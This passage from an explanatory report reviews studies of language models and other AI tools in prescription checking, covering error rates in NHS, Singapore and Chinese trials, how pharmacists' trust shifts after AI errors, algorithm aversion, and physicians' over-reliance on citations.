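4. It calculates both daily totals. The model's order comes to 2 × 80 = 160 mg, while the rule allows 80 mg.
5. It warns the doctor, or has the model revise the answer.

Like older alert software, the check can only compare a dose with the rule it has selected. If nobody has entered the kidney result, the software may apply the ordinary rule and approve 160 mg. Several of the errors described earlier would also pass:

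| Advice | Would a dose check stop it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 250 mL of 23.4 percent salt solution | Yes | The usual dose is 30 mL |
| Methylprednisolone 1 g a day for a wrong diagnosis | Probably not | The dose suits the diagnosis in the notes |
| Enoxaparin for a patient with a heparin allergy | No | The dose is normal, so the software needs a separate allergy check |
| Warfarin without follow-up blood tests | No | The dose is normal and the missing tests are not a dose |

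Software can close some of these gaps. Hospitals already have programs that compare drugs with a patient's allergies, and a database could require a blood test with every warfarin order. But each added rule can produce false alarms, which may add to alert fatigue.

A dose check is still worth having for the kind of error that Bergsbaken and colleagues found in the heart medication answer, where the tool recommended too much of a real drug. It probably would not have caught the error in the answer to their miscarriage question, which cited a study that enrolled the wrong patients.

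## AI medication review in the NHS, Singapore and China

A language model can take the place of a database in checking prescriptions that doctors have already written, and flag any that look wrong. If the model misses an error, the patient is no worse off than without it, as long as the pharmacist still checks as carefully. If it raises a false alarm, the pharmacist loses time or, worse, somebody stops a drug that the patient needs.

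The most detailed test on real patients is *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, by researchers from the UK government and several universities. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, to look for medication problems in patients' health records. The model received coded entries such as diagnoses, test results and prescriptions, but no free-text clinical notes, and it could not consult a drug reference.

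### How the researchers chose and judged the patients

The records covered 2,125,549 adults in Cheshire and Merseyside, in northwest England. From a test set of 200,000 of them, the researchers picked 300:

- 100 whose records broke one of ten prescribing safety rules, for example by showing methotrexate, an arthritis drug, without the folic acid that should go with it
- 100 who broke none of the rules but resembled the first group in age, sex, number of prescriptions and recent contact with their doctor
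- 100 others who broke none of the rules, half of whom the model had flagged

They dropped 23 patients because of poor data, which left 277. One experienced clinician judged every case with the model's answer in view.

The clinician found that 206 patients had a problem that called for action and 71 did not. The model flagged all 206, a sensitivity of 100 percent, and did not flag 59 of the other 71, a specificity of 83.1 percent.

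The perfect sensitivity is probably an overestimate, because a clinician who can see the model's answer may easily miss a problem that the answer doesn't mention. The researchers looked for this effect by running the model ten times on each patient. On a repeat run, the model flagged 96 percent of the patients it had flagged the first time, but also 37 percent of those it had not. From these rates, they calculated that the model would agree with its own first verdicts about 88 percent of the time, whereas the clinician agreed with them 95.7 percent of the time.

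If the newly flagged patients really had a problem with their medication, the clinician missed it and the reported sensitivity is too high. If they didn't, the reported specificity depends on the first run having happened not to flag them.

### From a flag to the right remedy

The model's answer was fully right for only 130 of the 277 patients, or 46.9 percent. Even that figure flatters it, because for 59 of the 130 the right answer was to do nothing. Among the patients with a problem, the numbers fell at each step:

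| Step | Patients |
|---|---|
| The clinician found a problem | 206 |
| The model flagged the patient | 206 |
| It listed all the real problems and no false ones | 121 |
| It also proposed the right remedy | 71 |

A patient who needed a change had about a one in three chance of getting an entirely correct review. Of the 85 patients whose reviews failed at the third step, 57 had reviews in which the model listed false problems among the real ones. For the other 28, the model listed only real problems but missed at least one. At the last step, 46 remedies were partly right and four were wrong.

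The gap arises because sensitivity counts a patient with a problem as detected if the model flags any issue. For example, a man might take methotrexate without folic acid and also take two drugs that interact. If the model flags only the interaction, he counts as detected, even though the model missed the lack of folic acid.

This happened to some of the patients whose records broke a safety rule. The clinician confirmed the rule's finding in 52 of them. The model flagged all 52 but named that problem in only 43, so in nine patients it missed an error that a simple written rule had caught. The clinician thought about 30 percent of the rules' findings needed no action, but most of those patients had another problem that the rule didn't cover. A practice would do better to run the rules and a model together than to replace the rules.

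### Sound facts that did not fit the patient

The researchers counted 178 failures and sorted them into five types.

| Type of failure | Number | One patient |
|---|---|---|
| Acting without enough information | 51 | A 76-year-old woman with heart failure and an irregular heartbeat took verapamil, which can be dangerous in heart failure. The model recommended stopping it at once, without finding out whether she needed it to control her heart rate. |
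| Applying a guideline that didn't suit the patient | 49 | A frail 80-year-old woman with heart and kidney disease had come off aspirin, a statin and two other heart drugs nine months earlier. The model recommended restarting all four, though stopping them was reasonable near the end of life. |
| Misunderstanding how care works in practice | 30 | A 56-year-old woman took a 2 mg and a 4 mg tablet of perindopril, a blood pressure drug, each morning. The model called this a duplicate and recommended one 6 mg tablet, which doesn't exist. |
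| False facts | 25 | A 49-year-old man took 30 mg of the antidepressant citalopram a day. The model put the limit for his age at 20 mg, but it is 40 mg. |
| Right goal, unsafe steps | 23 | A 27-year-old woman with severe obesity took a contraceptive pill. The model recommended stopping it first and discussing another method afterwards, which could have left her unprotected. |

False facts therefore made up 25 of the 178 failures, or 14 percent. The other 153 were failures of context, including 49 in which the model gave standard advice that didn't suit the individual. Checking a drug database would have corrected the citalopram limit, but it could not have shown that an 80-year-old woman near the end of her life had good reason to stop taking a statin.

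The ratio of about six to one depends partly on how the researchers sorted the failures. They classed the perindopril advice as a practice failure, although it includes an invented tablet. The 51 cases of acting without enough information include nine in which the model missed a danger, such as absent folic acid. Those nine are omissions, which were also the most common severe errors in NOHARM. Even if a dozen cases moved between categories, context failures would still be much more common.

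The prompt probably caused some of the premature advice. It required specific actions and ruled out vague ones, and the model had no way to request more information. The prompt's example of a good answer began "Stop verapamil immediately." The verapamil case in the table was the only one of the 178 failures that a clinician rated as potentially severe. The example was about a different danger, combining verapamil with another heart drug, so it may not have caused the mistake, but it wouldn't have made the model more cautious.

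But clearer instructions wouldn't have fixed everything. The prompt also explained that doctors commonly prescribe two strengths of a drug to reach a dose, and the model still treated such pairs as mistakes.

Most of the failures were minor. If someone had followed the advice without checking it, 48.3 percent would have caused no harm, 43.5 percent mild harm and 7.5 percent moderate harm. No failure seemed likely to kill anyone. This is reassuring about reviews of long-term prescriptions, where a doctor usually has time to reverse a bad decision, but it is little evidence about intensive care. The model did worse on the patients who most need a review. Its average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.83 for people on up to four drugs and 0.65 for those on 15 or more.

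### Pharmacists with and without the model

The NHS study had no comparison with a clinician working alone, so it can't show whether the model finds errors that people would otherwise miss. Ong and colleagues made that comparison in Singapore. They wrote 40 fictional hospital cases across 16 specialties and planted 91 errors in them, adapted from errors that their hospital's pharmacists had reported. A typical patient had 13 medication orders. Six pharmacists each reviewed seven or eight cases without help and a different seven or eight with a review by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had up to an hour and a half for each set.

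An expert panel judged 29 of the 91 errors capable of serious harm. The table gives the share of errors that each arrangement caught. The serious-error figure for pharmacists working alone is calculated from the reported 1.5-fold increase when the model was added.

| | Model alone | Pharmacist alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 51 percent | 46 percent | 61 percent |
| Errors capable of serious harm | 52 percent | About 44 percent | 66 percent |

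If the 66 percent applied evenly to the 29 serious errors, the pharmacist and the model together would have caught about 19 and missed ten. False alarms also made up a smaller share of the problems the pharmacists named. With the model's help, 57 percent of those problems were real, compared with 52 percent without it.

These results are encouraging but inconclusive, because the overall differences among the three arrangements were not statistically significant (p = 0.38) and only six pharmacists took part.

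With the model, however, the pharmacists caught fewer dosing errors, 43 percent compared with 52 percent alone. Ong and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from general text instead of current dosing guidelines. Pharmacists may also have assumed that a dose was fine when a thorough-looking review didn't mention it. Wrong dosing was among the most common problems in these cases, so a hospital that introduced such a tool would be wise to keep a separate dose check.

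A Chinese study by Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, found a much larger benefit. It used 213 real prescriptions from a teaching hospital. For each prescription, one of two junior pharmacists worked alone and the other worked with Qwen3-14B, a small open model from Alibaba. The model ran on the hospital's own server, so no patient data left the building. For every drug, the software looked up the official package insert by its code and added the relevant text to the prompt.

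Senior pharmacists, who hadn't seen any of these results, judged 62 of the prescriptions inappropriate. The junior pharmacists caught 34 of the 62 without the model and 61 with it. They also worked faster with the model, averaging 1.12 minutes per prescription instead of 2.33. That average excludes the 15 to 30 seconds the model needed for each prescription, because the hospital ran it beforehand.

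The task was easier than the one in Singapore. The median prescription had two drugs, and 51 of the errors were drugs that did not match the recorded diagnosis. The model could check for these mismatches using the package inserts in its prompt, which list each drug's approved uses. Liu and colleagues did not grade the errors by severity, and some mismatches may have occurred only because a doctor forgot to record a second diagnosis. More experienced pharmacists would probably have missed fewer errors on their own.

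The software also had no access to allergies, earlier drugs or kidney results, so it could only compare a dose with the range in the insert.

Without the package inserts, the model hallucinated on 42 of the 213 prescriptions, most often by giving wrong dosing advice or inventing an interaction. With them, it hallucinated on ten, and eight of those errors concerned interactions. None of the prescriptions contained a clinically significant interaction, so the study can show the model's false alarms about interactions but not whether it would find a real one.

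### A false alarm and a missed error

In Liu and colleagues' study, the model flagged 77 prescriptions, including 15 that senior pharmacists had judged appropriate. Junior pharmacists dismissed ten of these 15 flags and accepted five. When the senior pharmacists looked again, they decided that three of the five prescriptions did have a problem. The junior pharmacists had therefore wrongly marked two prescriptions as errors after a false flag. By the same revised standard, the pharmacists working without the model had wrongly marked six.

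The wrong flags harmed nobody because the study used old prescriptions. In a working pharmacy, someone would have called a doctor about two good prescriptions. Most doctors would presumably have defended them, but a doctor who agreed to a change could have taken a patient off a useful drug. The pharmacists also dismissed one correct flag, and the error it identified was the only one they missed when working with the model.

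Dismissing a false alarm takes a pharmacist about a minute, but when an error is missed, the patient goes home with an inappropriate prescription. The number of false alarms a hospital must accept for each extra error caught depends on how common errors are. In the study by Liu and colleagues, 29 percent of prescriptions were inappropriate, and they warn that the proportion will be lower in many clinics. The table applies the study's rates to 1,000 prescriptions, first with errors in 29 percent and then with errors in 5 percent.

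| Per 1,000 prescriptions | 29 percent have an error | 5 percent have an error |
|---|---|---|
| Errors missed by a pharmacist alone | 131 | 23 |
| Errors missed by a pharmacist with the model | 5 | 1 |
| False alarms from the model | 70 | 94 |
| Time spent on false alarms, at 1.12 minutes each | 79 minutes | 106 minutes |

If 5 percent of prescriptions contained errors, the hospital would deal with 94 false alarms to catch 22 more errors. For each extra error caught, a pharmacist would spend about five minutes on about four false alarms. A false alarm may well take longer to check than the average prescription, but even if it took three times as long, the extra work seems worthwhile if the errors matter.

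The calculation assumes that the pharmacist keeps considering every flag. At the 5 percent rate, only about 35 percent of flags would be correct, compared with 80 percent in the study, and pharmacists could develop alert fatigue. False alarms and missed errors can also change how much pharmacists trust the tool, not necessarily in proportion to the harm each causes.

Correct flags also take time. The model flagged 46 percent of the NHS patients with no breach of the safety rules. A practice with 10,000 such adults could expect about 4,600 flags, and the clinician's judgments suggest that nine in ten would be justified. A doctor would still have to read each one and work out the remedy, because the one the model proposed was often incomplete. The NHS already lacks the staff to meet its targets for medication reviews.

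### Errors that the model doesn't flag

Liu and colleagues couldn't observe what happens when the model misses an error, because it flagged all 62 inappropriate prescriptions. Other models have missed many errors. Huang, Sun and Liu, who also compared chatbots on China's pharmacist licensing exam, gave five of them 100 prescriptions from a national pharmacists' competition. *Performance of large language models in prescription review* (2026) reports that Kimi found 70 percent of the 270 known problems in these prescriptions, while ChatGPT, running the small and dated GPT-4o-mini, found 45 percent.

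The competition was a stricter test because a chatbot had to name each problem and give the right reason, but the package inserts may also explain part of the difference. The version of Qwen that Huang and colleagues tested found only 17 percent of the drugs that didn't match the diagnosis. The smaller Qwen model in Liu and colleagues' hospital, which had the approved uses in its prompt, flagged every prescription with such a mismatch.

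A model that misses about half the errors can still be useful, but only if the pharmacist keeps checking the prescriptions it doesn't flag. Suppose a pharmacist working alone catches 55 of every 100 errors, and a model flags 45. If she also reviews the unflagged prescriptions and is as good at finding errors there as anywhere else, she will catch 55 percent of the remaining 55, or about 30, for a combined total of about 75. If she looks only at the flags, she can catch 45 at most, which is fewer than the 55 she would catch without the model.

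Liu and colleagues attribute part of the time saved in their study to the flags, which let pharmacists concentrate on suspect prescriptions. NUHS (2026), a Singapore hospital group, also hopes to save pharmacists' time. It announced in July that it had introduced four AI tools for reconciling, triaging and verifying medication, partly to free pharmacists for more complex work. Liu and colleagues warn that busy pharmacists may give unflagged prescriptions too little attention, and recommend auditing those prescriptions regularly. A hospital could have a second pharmacist review a random sample of them without the model, and compare the number of missed errors with the number before it introduced the tool.

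## Pharmacists' trust after an AI error

The best measurements of how pharmacists' trust changes after a drug error come from experiments with an AI that recognizes pills in photographs and recommends accepting or rejecting a filled bottle. It is not a language model and can't invent a dose or write a persuasive paragraph, so the experiments bear on hallucination only by analogy. The analogy is reasonable in that the pharmacist gets advice that is usually right and sometimes wrong. It is weaker when it comes to checking that advice, because a pharmacist can compare two photographs in seconds but has to open a drug reference and the patient's record to check a dose.

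### One hundred bottles

In *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025), 30 licensed US pharmacists checked 100 bottles with an AI's help. The screen showed a photograph of the pills in the bottle beside a reference image of the prescribed drug. After each decision, the software showed the pharmacist whether the decision was correct and whether the bottle held the right drug. The pharmacist then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 100.

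The AI normally identifies more than 98 percent of pills correctly. The researchers chose a set of pictures on which only 82 percent of its advice was right, so that every participant would see enough errors. On these pictures, the AI correctly approved 60 bottles and rejected 22. It also rejected 16 bottles that held the right drug and approved two that held the wrong one.

For each bottle i after the first, the researchers calculated

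trust change(i) = Trust(i) − Trust(i − 1).

Trust change is the difference between a pharmacist's ratings of the AI after one bottle and after the next, so a fall from 75 to 60 is a change of −15. Errors changed trust much more than correct advice did (z = −11.30, a gap far too large to be chance). The pharmacists showed this negativity bias even though they had scored 72 out of 100 on a survey of their general willingness to trust automation before the experiment.

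Pharmacists also lost more trust in the AI when it approved a wrong drug than when it rejected a right one. This makes sense, because a wrong approval can send a patient home with the wrong drug, while a needless rejection wastes a minute. One pharmacist said that AI "should be there as a cautionary tool." The difference in trust was clear only among the 15 pharmacists who also saw an uncertainty plot. Among the other 15, it was small and could easily have been chance (p = 0.255).

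### Confident errors

The AI makes 50 slightly different predictions for each picture, and the plot shows how the resulting probabilities are spread. A single green bar means the predictions agree, and a wide band of colors means they don't.

When the AI approved a wrong drug, the plot could show high certainty. Kim and colleagues suggest that pharmacists saw this as a "confident" error and lost more trust in the AI as a result. The explanation is plausible, and earlier research on alarms is consistent with it. But the researchers didn't test it directly, which would have required showing the same error with a high-certainty plot to some pharmacists and a low-certainty plot to others.

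Only two of the 100 bottles were wrong approvals, so the finding is based on 30 ratings from each group. All the pharmacists also saw the same bottles in the same order. If the picture of either wrongly approved bottle showed an obvious mismatch, it would have affected all their ratings, and nobody can separate that from the effect of wrong approvals in general.

The plot sometimes lowered trust in the AI when its advice was right. For 16 of the 22 wrong drugs that the AI correctly rejected, the plot showed a wide spread. Trust fell after these correct rejections among pharmacists who saw the plot and rose among those who didn't. Developers who honestly display an AI's uncertainty may therefore lose some of its users' trust, much as a model that answers "I don't know" loses points on most tests.

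Even so, the pharmacists with the plot trusted the AI more at the end of the experiment. The reported p-value of 0.04 comes from a one-sided test, which assumes that the plot can only raise trust. A two-sided test would give about 0.07. Average trust over the whole block was 76.9 with the plot and 70.3 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

An uncertainty display for a language model would need a measure that tracks the model's accuracy. If a screen had shown GPT-5-chat's stated confidence in the potassium test, every mistake would have appeared as a confident error.

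### What the same pharmacists decided

Trust ratings don't measure whether the pharmacists followed the AI's advice. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports their decisions in the same randomized experiment. The 30 pharmacists had also checked 100 other bottles without AI. The table gives the share of correct decisions.

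| AI's advice | No AI | AI without plot | AI with plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly approves the right drug | 94.6 percent | 99.2 percent | 94.1 percent |
| Correctly rejects a wrong drug | 81.2 percent | 91.8 percent | 96.1 percent |
| Wrongly rejects the right drug | 94.6 percent | 81.2 percent | 86.2 percent |
| Wrongly approves a wrong drug | 81.2 percent | 76.7 percent | 83.3 percent |
| All bottles | 91.3 percent | 94.2 percent | 93.1 percent |

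The figures without AI are the pharmacists' rates for all right drugs and all wrong drugs, because there was no AI advice to group the drugs by.

Good advice from the AI helped pharmacists most in spotting a wrong drug, which was where they were weakest. Bad advice was most clearly harmful when the AI rejected a bottle that was fine. Pharmacists wrongly rejected about 5 percent of such bottles when working alone, and 19 percent when they got bad advice without a plot.

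Lester and colleagues conclude that the plot protected pharmacists against wrong approvals, because 83.3 percent of decisions were correct with it and 76.7 percent without it. Each group made only 30 of these decisions, so 25 were correct with the plot and 23 without it. That difference, based on only two pictures, is very weak evidence that the plot keeps wrong drugs from patients.

The plot also led pharmacists to reject more bottles needlessly. At the rates in the table, they would reject 59 of every 1,000 correctly filled bottles that the AI had approved if they saw the plot, compared with 8 if they didn't. Lester and colleagues think the plot made pharmacists more cautious by reminding them that the AI could be wrong.

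Pharmacists with the plot ended with more trust in the AI than those without it, but followed its recommendations slightly less often. After weighting the table by the number of bottles of each kind, those with the plot followed about 80 of every 100 recommendations, and those without it followed about 83.

These comparisons depend on groups of 15, which chance had left uneven. The pharmacists with the plot were 36 years old on average, and the others were 43. This difference may help explain two findings that are hard to reconcile. Lester and colleagues found that pharmacists with the plot decided faster. When the AI wrongly rejected a good bottle, they took 7.6 seconds and the others took 9.3. Tsai, Kim and colleagues tracked the eyes of the same 30 people in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (2025) and found that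 displaying uncertainty made them look longer at the original pictures.

The eye-tracking data are more useful for understanding how pharmacists responded to bad advice, which also made them look longer at the pictures. They seem to have sensed a conflict between the advice and the pictures and checked again. They could do so because the pictures were on the same screen as the advice, but the information needed to check a dose often isn't.

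### Advice before or after the decision

Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust*, tested two ways of timing AI advice on 50 pharmacists. In one block of 100 bottles, the pharmacists saw the advice from the start. In another, they decided first, and the software interrupted only if the AI disagreed. The AI was about 79 percent accurate.

Pharmacists' trust again showed a negativity bias. It changed by 2.98 points on average after correct advice and by 15.80 points after an error.

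Interruptions seemed to unsettle pharmacists' trust most. Trust changed by an average of 15.4 points when the AI objected to a decision, 5.9 points when the advice was visible from the start, and 2.6 points when the software stayed silent because the AI agreed. But these averages don't separate the effect of timing from that of accuracy. The pharmacists were usually right, so the AI was usually wrong when it disagreed with them. In the study, 837 of the AI's 1,031 objections were mistaken, while its silent agreement was correct nearly 99 percent of the time. Most of the gap between 15.4 and 2.6 points is probably due to negativity bias.

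The comparison is fairer within one kind of error. When the AI rejected a correct drug, pharmacists' trust fell by about 18 points if the AI had interrupted them and 16 points if its advice had been visible all along. The timing of the advice therefore seems to have a real but small effect.

Even those two figures need some caution, because the study's numbers are inconsistent. It describes 16 wrong rejections and 5 wrong approvals in each block, which for 50 pharmacists would give 800 and 250 ratings. But the results list 76 ratings for wrong rejections and 800 for wrong approvals when the advice was visible from the start. Some labels or counts may have been swapped. We therefore can't tell from the study whether wrong approvals lowered trust more than wrong rejections, although both clearly lowered it.

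### How accurate a tool must be to keep its trust

Negativity bias implies that a tool can be right most of the time and still lose trust. For illustration, suppose that each correct answer adds 1 point of trust and each error removes 5. If p is the share of correct answers, trust holds steady when

p × 1 = (1 − p) × 5,

which gives p = 5 ÷ 6, or 83.3 percent. At 90 percent accuracy, trust rises by 40 points over 100 answers. At 80 percent it falls by 20.

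The averages from the 2026 experiment give almost the same threshold, since 15.80 ÷ (15.80 + 2.98) is 84 percent. But adding up those averages produces an absurd result. With 79 correct answers and 21 errors, trust would change by

(79 × 2.98) − (21 × 15.80) = −96 points

in a single block, so a pharmacist who began at 70 would finish below zero.

The sum fails because errors don't all lower trust by the same amount. Kim and colleagues found that trust stabilizes as people learn what to expect. Each error lowered trust by about 0.4 points less than the previous one, and each correct answer raised it by about 0.04 points less. If the first error lowered trust by 20 points, the twentieth would lower it by about 12. Someone near the bottom of the scale also has little trust left to lose. The threshold of 83.3 percent may describe a pharmacist's first days with a tool, but it can't predict trust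 after a year.

The pharmacists may have been reasoning correctly, in which case this pattern is not a bias. Suppose a pharmacist thinks a new tool is equally likely to be 98 percent or 80 percent accurate. After one correct answer, the probability that the tool is the more accurate kind rises from 50 to 55 percent, because both kinds are usually right. After one error, it falls from 50 to 9 percent, because the less accurate kind makes ten times as many errors. A rational observer's estimate would therefore change about eight times as much after an error as after a correct answer.

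The threshold also does not reflect whether the tool is useful. Pharmacists might lose trust in a tool that is right 80 percent of the time even if it catches errors that nobody else would find, and they could gain trust in one that is right 90 percent of the time even if its answers are worse than those they would have reached alone.

### Errors that nobody reports

In both pharmacist experiments, the software revealed every error within seconds, but in practice a clinician may never learn of one. If a model recommends too much of a blood thinner, the patient may bleed two weeks later and go to another hospital. If it recommends too little of an antibiotic, the patient may recover anyway.

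*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to test how much this feedback matters. In the third experiment, psychology students answered questions on physics, probability and similar subjects, then either discussed five of them with GPT-4.5 or received a one-line hint. The advice on the first four questions was either always right or always wrong. On the fifth, every student received advice against a correct answer they had given with great confidence.

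Among students who discussed the questions and learned the correct answer after each one, 67 percent gave up their right answer if the adviser had been reliable, and 21 percent did so if it had been wrong four times in a row. Among those who got no feedback, 38 percent gave up their right answer if the adviser had been reliable and 48 percent did so if it had been wrong, a difference that was not statistically significant.

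Students who received feedback learned that the reliable adviser deserved trust, and they then followed its one error more often than students who received none. This matters for clinical tools that are right most of the time, because a good record makes users more likely to follow the next mistake.

The analogy with pill recognition is limited because that software gives a verdict without explaining it. In the experiment, a similar one-line hint changed 17 percent of students' final answers, while a conversation changed 42 percent. A language model that explains its wrong dose may therefore be harder to resist than the pill software.

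Clinicians should do better than these students, who were answering puzzles outside their expertise against a model instructed to persuade them. Knowledge seemed to help. In the first two experiments, on opening questions that students felt sure about, the adviser persuaded them 84 percent of the time when it argued for the truth and 57 percent when it argued for a falsehood. This difference disappeared on questions where students were unsure, which is presumably when doctors most often consult a model.

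Unnoticed errors can make a worse tool seem better. Suppose a doctor uses two imaginary tools, with the same illustrative rule of 1 point gained and 5 points lost. Tool A makes obvious mistakes, such as recommending a drug that doesn't exist, and she notices all of them. Tool B makes subtle mistakes, such as omitting a blood test, and she notices only a fifth of them.

| Per 100 answers | Tool A | Tool B |
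|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 90 | 75 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 25 |
| Errors the doctor notices | 10 | 5 |
| Answers that seem right to her | 90 | 95 |
| Change in trust | 90 − 50 = +40 | 95 − 25 = +70 |

Tool B makes two and a half times as many errors and gains more trust. The calculation leaves out stabilization and assumes the doctor gives full credit for answers she hasn't checked.

Suppose instead that she ignores unchecked answers, and a pharmacist checks 20 random answers from each tool and tells her the results. On average, Tool A would have 18 right and 2 wrong, a change of +8, and Tool B would have 15 right and 5 wrong, a change of −10. She could then rank the tools correctly from a fairly small audit.

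### Do people abandon a tool that errs?

Algorithm aversion means abandoning an algorithm that outperforms the alternative. The pill experiments are a weak test of it, because the AI's advice was right for 82 percent of bottles and the pharmacists alone were right for 91 percent, so losing trust in the AI would be reasonable.

The idea comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies with statistical models. In the first, 361 people used application data to predict how well students had done in a business degree. Some saw the results of 15 of the model's forecasts, some saw the results of their own, and others saw both or neither. Each person then chose whether a cash bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students.

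People who had seen the model's results were much less likely to choose it. Their confidence in it averaged about 2.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 among people who had seen no results. Seeing their own errors did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves. Yet across the five studies, 83 percent of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better.

The finding is narrower than its name suggests. People who had seen no forecasts were more confident in the model than in themselves, so the studies don't show a general dislike of machines. The model's forecasts missed by about 23 percentiles on average and people's own by about 27, so participants saw frequent misses and only a modest advantage for the model. They also had to accept the model for all ten forecasts or for none.

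A clinician rarely has to choose between relying on a tool completely and not using it, because she can accept one answer and change the next. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. A doctor who can edit a suggested dose may therefore keep using a tool after seeing it fail.

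*Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, which repeated this kind of forecasting test, found that the aversion disappeared as the AI's reported error became smaller. This suggests that better models will provoke less aversion, though the finding may not apply to a single lethal dosing error, which is very different from a slightly inaccurate forecast.

People seem to reduce their reliance on generative AI gradually as it makes more errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 US adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them. They then bid to use the tool on a task that paid 50 cents if the tool succeeded. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively.

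If the tool had kept the same success rates, those chances would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. From the lowest error rate to the highest, the value fell by 20 cents but the bids fell by only 6. Participants undervalued the tool at every error rate, and most of all when it worked best. They may have doubted their ability to instruct it, since they had to write the prompts themselves. Errors on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than errors on hard ones, so mistakes on easy tasks may harm a tool's reputation less than one would expect.

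People may also judge AI errors harshly partly because AI is new. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, gave people a story in which a college tested its admissions process, and either an official or an algorithm missed 16 of 30 students who would fail to graduate. When the story described human officials as the usual method, readers rated the algorithm's mistake 5.0 out of 6 for seriousness and concern, and the same mistake by an official 4.2. When it described algorithms as the usual method, the ratings were 4.9 for the algorithm and 4.6 for the official. The case was fictional, but the results suggest that clinicians may become more forgiving as AI drug advice becomes routine.

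Clinicians could also override a tool they trust. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) presents a mathematical model in which workers want to look skilled. A worker who never overrides an algorithm gives the employer little reason to keep him, so he sometimes overrides it even when his own information is less accurate. If pharmacists behave this way, two who trust a tool equally could override it at different rates because only one is worried about her job.

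## Physicians who give up a right answer for a wrong one from AI

To tell whether AI advice improves or worsens a clinician's decision, researchers need to know what the clinician would have decided without it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (August 2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues recorded this for 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. The study used CORA, a retrieval tool that searches guidelines and a textbook.

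Each physician worked through 16 multiple-choice questions in the same way:

1. The physician read the question and chose an answer alone.
2. The screen showed CORA's answer and up to five source passages, and the physician marked each passage as supporting that answer or not.
3. The physician kept the original answer or changed it.

The invitation did not mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong, and the physicians never learned which ones. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 percent without CORA to 82.6 percent with it. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one got worse. The table shows all 736 decisions.

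| | Right after seeing CORA | Wrong after seeing CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 498 | 23 |
| Wrong alone | 110 | 105 |

The physicians changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones, a ratio of nearly five to one. Some of the corrections might have happened without CORA, but the study had no group that took a second look at the questions unaided or consulted a textbook, so the results don't show how many.

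### Two rates of reliance

The ratio of good changes to bad ones depends partly on how often the tool is right. A tool that is nearly always right will produce few bad changes even if physicians copy it blindly. Chanda and colleagues therefore use two rates, which count only the questions where the advice could have changed the result:

relative AI reliance = right advice adopted ÷ right advice given to physicians who were wrong = 110 ÷ 171 = 64.3 percent

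relative self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ wrong advice given to physicians who were right = 31 ÷ 48 = 64.6 percent

A physician who always relied on the AI appropriately would score 100 percent on both rates. A physician who always copied CORA would score 100 percent on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance. The two rates add up to 100 for anyone who switches equally often whether the advice is right or wrong. These physicians' rates add up to 129, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent.

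If physicians kept 31 of 48 right answers after wrong advice, they gave up 17, but the study reports 23 overturned answers in all. In the other six cases, physicians apparently abandoned a right answer that CORA had agreed with, and Chanda and colleagues don't explain why.

In this test, physicians failed to adopt a right answer from CORA more often (61 times) than they gave in to a wrong one (17 times). Judging by the counts, CORA was right 87.5 percent of the time, so a physician who copied all its answers would have been more accurate than the group (82.6 percent).

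That would be a poor reason to copy a tool's answer in a clinic. The researchers drew the questions only from those for which CORA rated the evidence it found as sufficient, less than half of the original collection. A real patient may well have a problem that the guidelines don't cover.

### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

Physicians behaved very differently depending on whether they thought that at least one passage supported CORA's answer.

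| | Physician saw support | Physician saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice adopted | 93 of 121 (76.9 percent) | 17 of 50 (34.0 percent) |
| Wrong advice resisted | 8 of 23 (34.8 percent) | 23 of 25 (92.0 percent) |

Physicians who had the right answer almost always kept it when CORA was wrong and its citations looked unhelpful, but they gave it up in 15 of 23 cases when a citation seemed to support CORA's wrong answer.

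Physicians switched to CORA's answer more often when they perceived a citation as supporting it. With perceived support, they switched to right advice 77 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent without it, and to wrong advice 65 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent. A supportive citation therefore seems to have made them more willing to accept CORA's answer whether or not it was correct.

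Accepting a well-supported answer from CORA was usually the right choice. Physicians saw support for CORA's answer in 144 of the disagreements where either they or CORA were right, and CORA was right in 121 of those. The exceptions are hard to catch partly because well-supported answers were usually right.

A citation can mislead a physician when the cited passage is about the right subject but doesn't support the answer. Suppose a tool recommends 15 mg of methotrexate a day for psoriasis and cites a guideline passage that describes 15 mg as an effective dose. The passage has the right drug, disease and number, but patients take methotrexate for psoriasis once a week, and taking it every day can kill them. To catch the error, the physician has to notice that the words "a day" appear only in the tool's answer. OpenEvidence's answer about a miscarriage had a similar fault.

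Chanda and colleagues argue that such a citation may be more dangerous than none, because it makes the answer look verifiable. They cite an earlier experiment in which citations raised people's trust in a model's answers even when the citations were random. The participants were not experts and only rated their trust.

The dermatology physicians had unusually good conditions for spotting a weak citation. They saw at most five passages, with the relevant sentences highlighted, and had to judge every one before they could continue. A doctor who uses OpenEvidence gets far more references and will probably open few of them.

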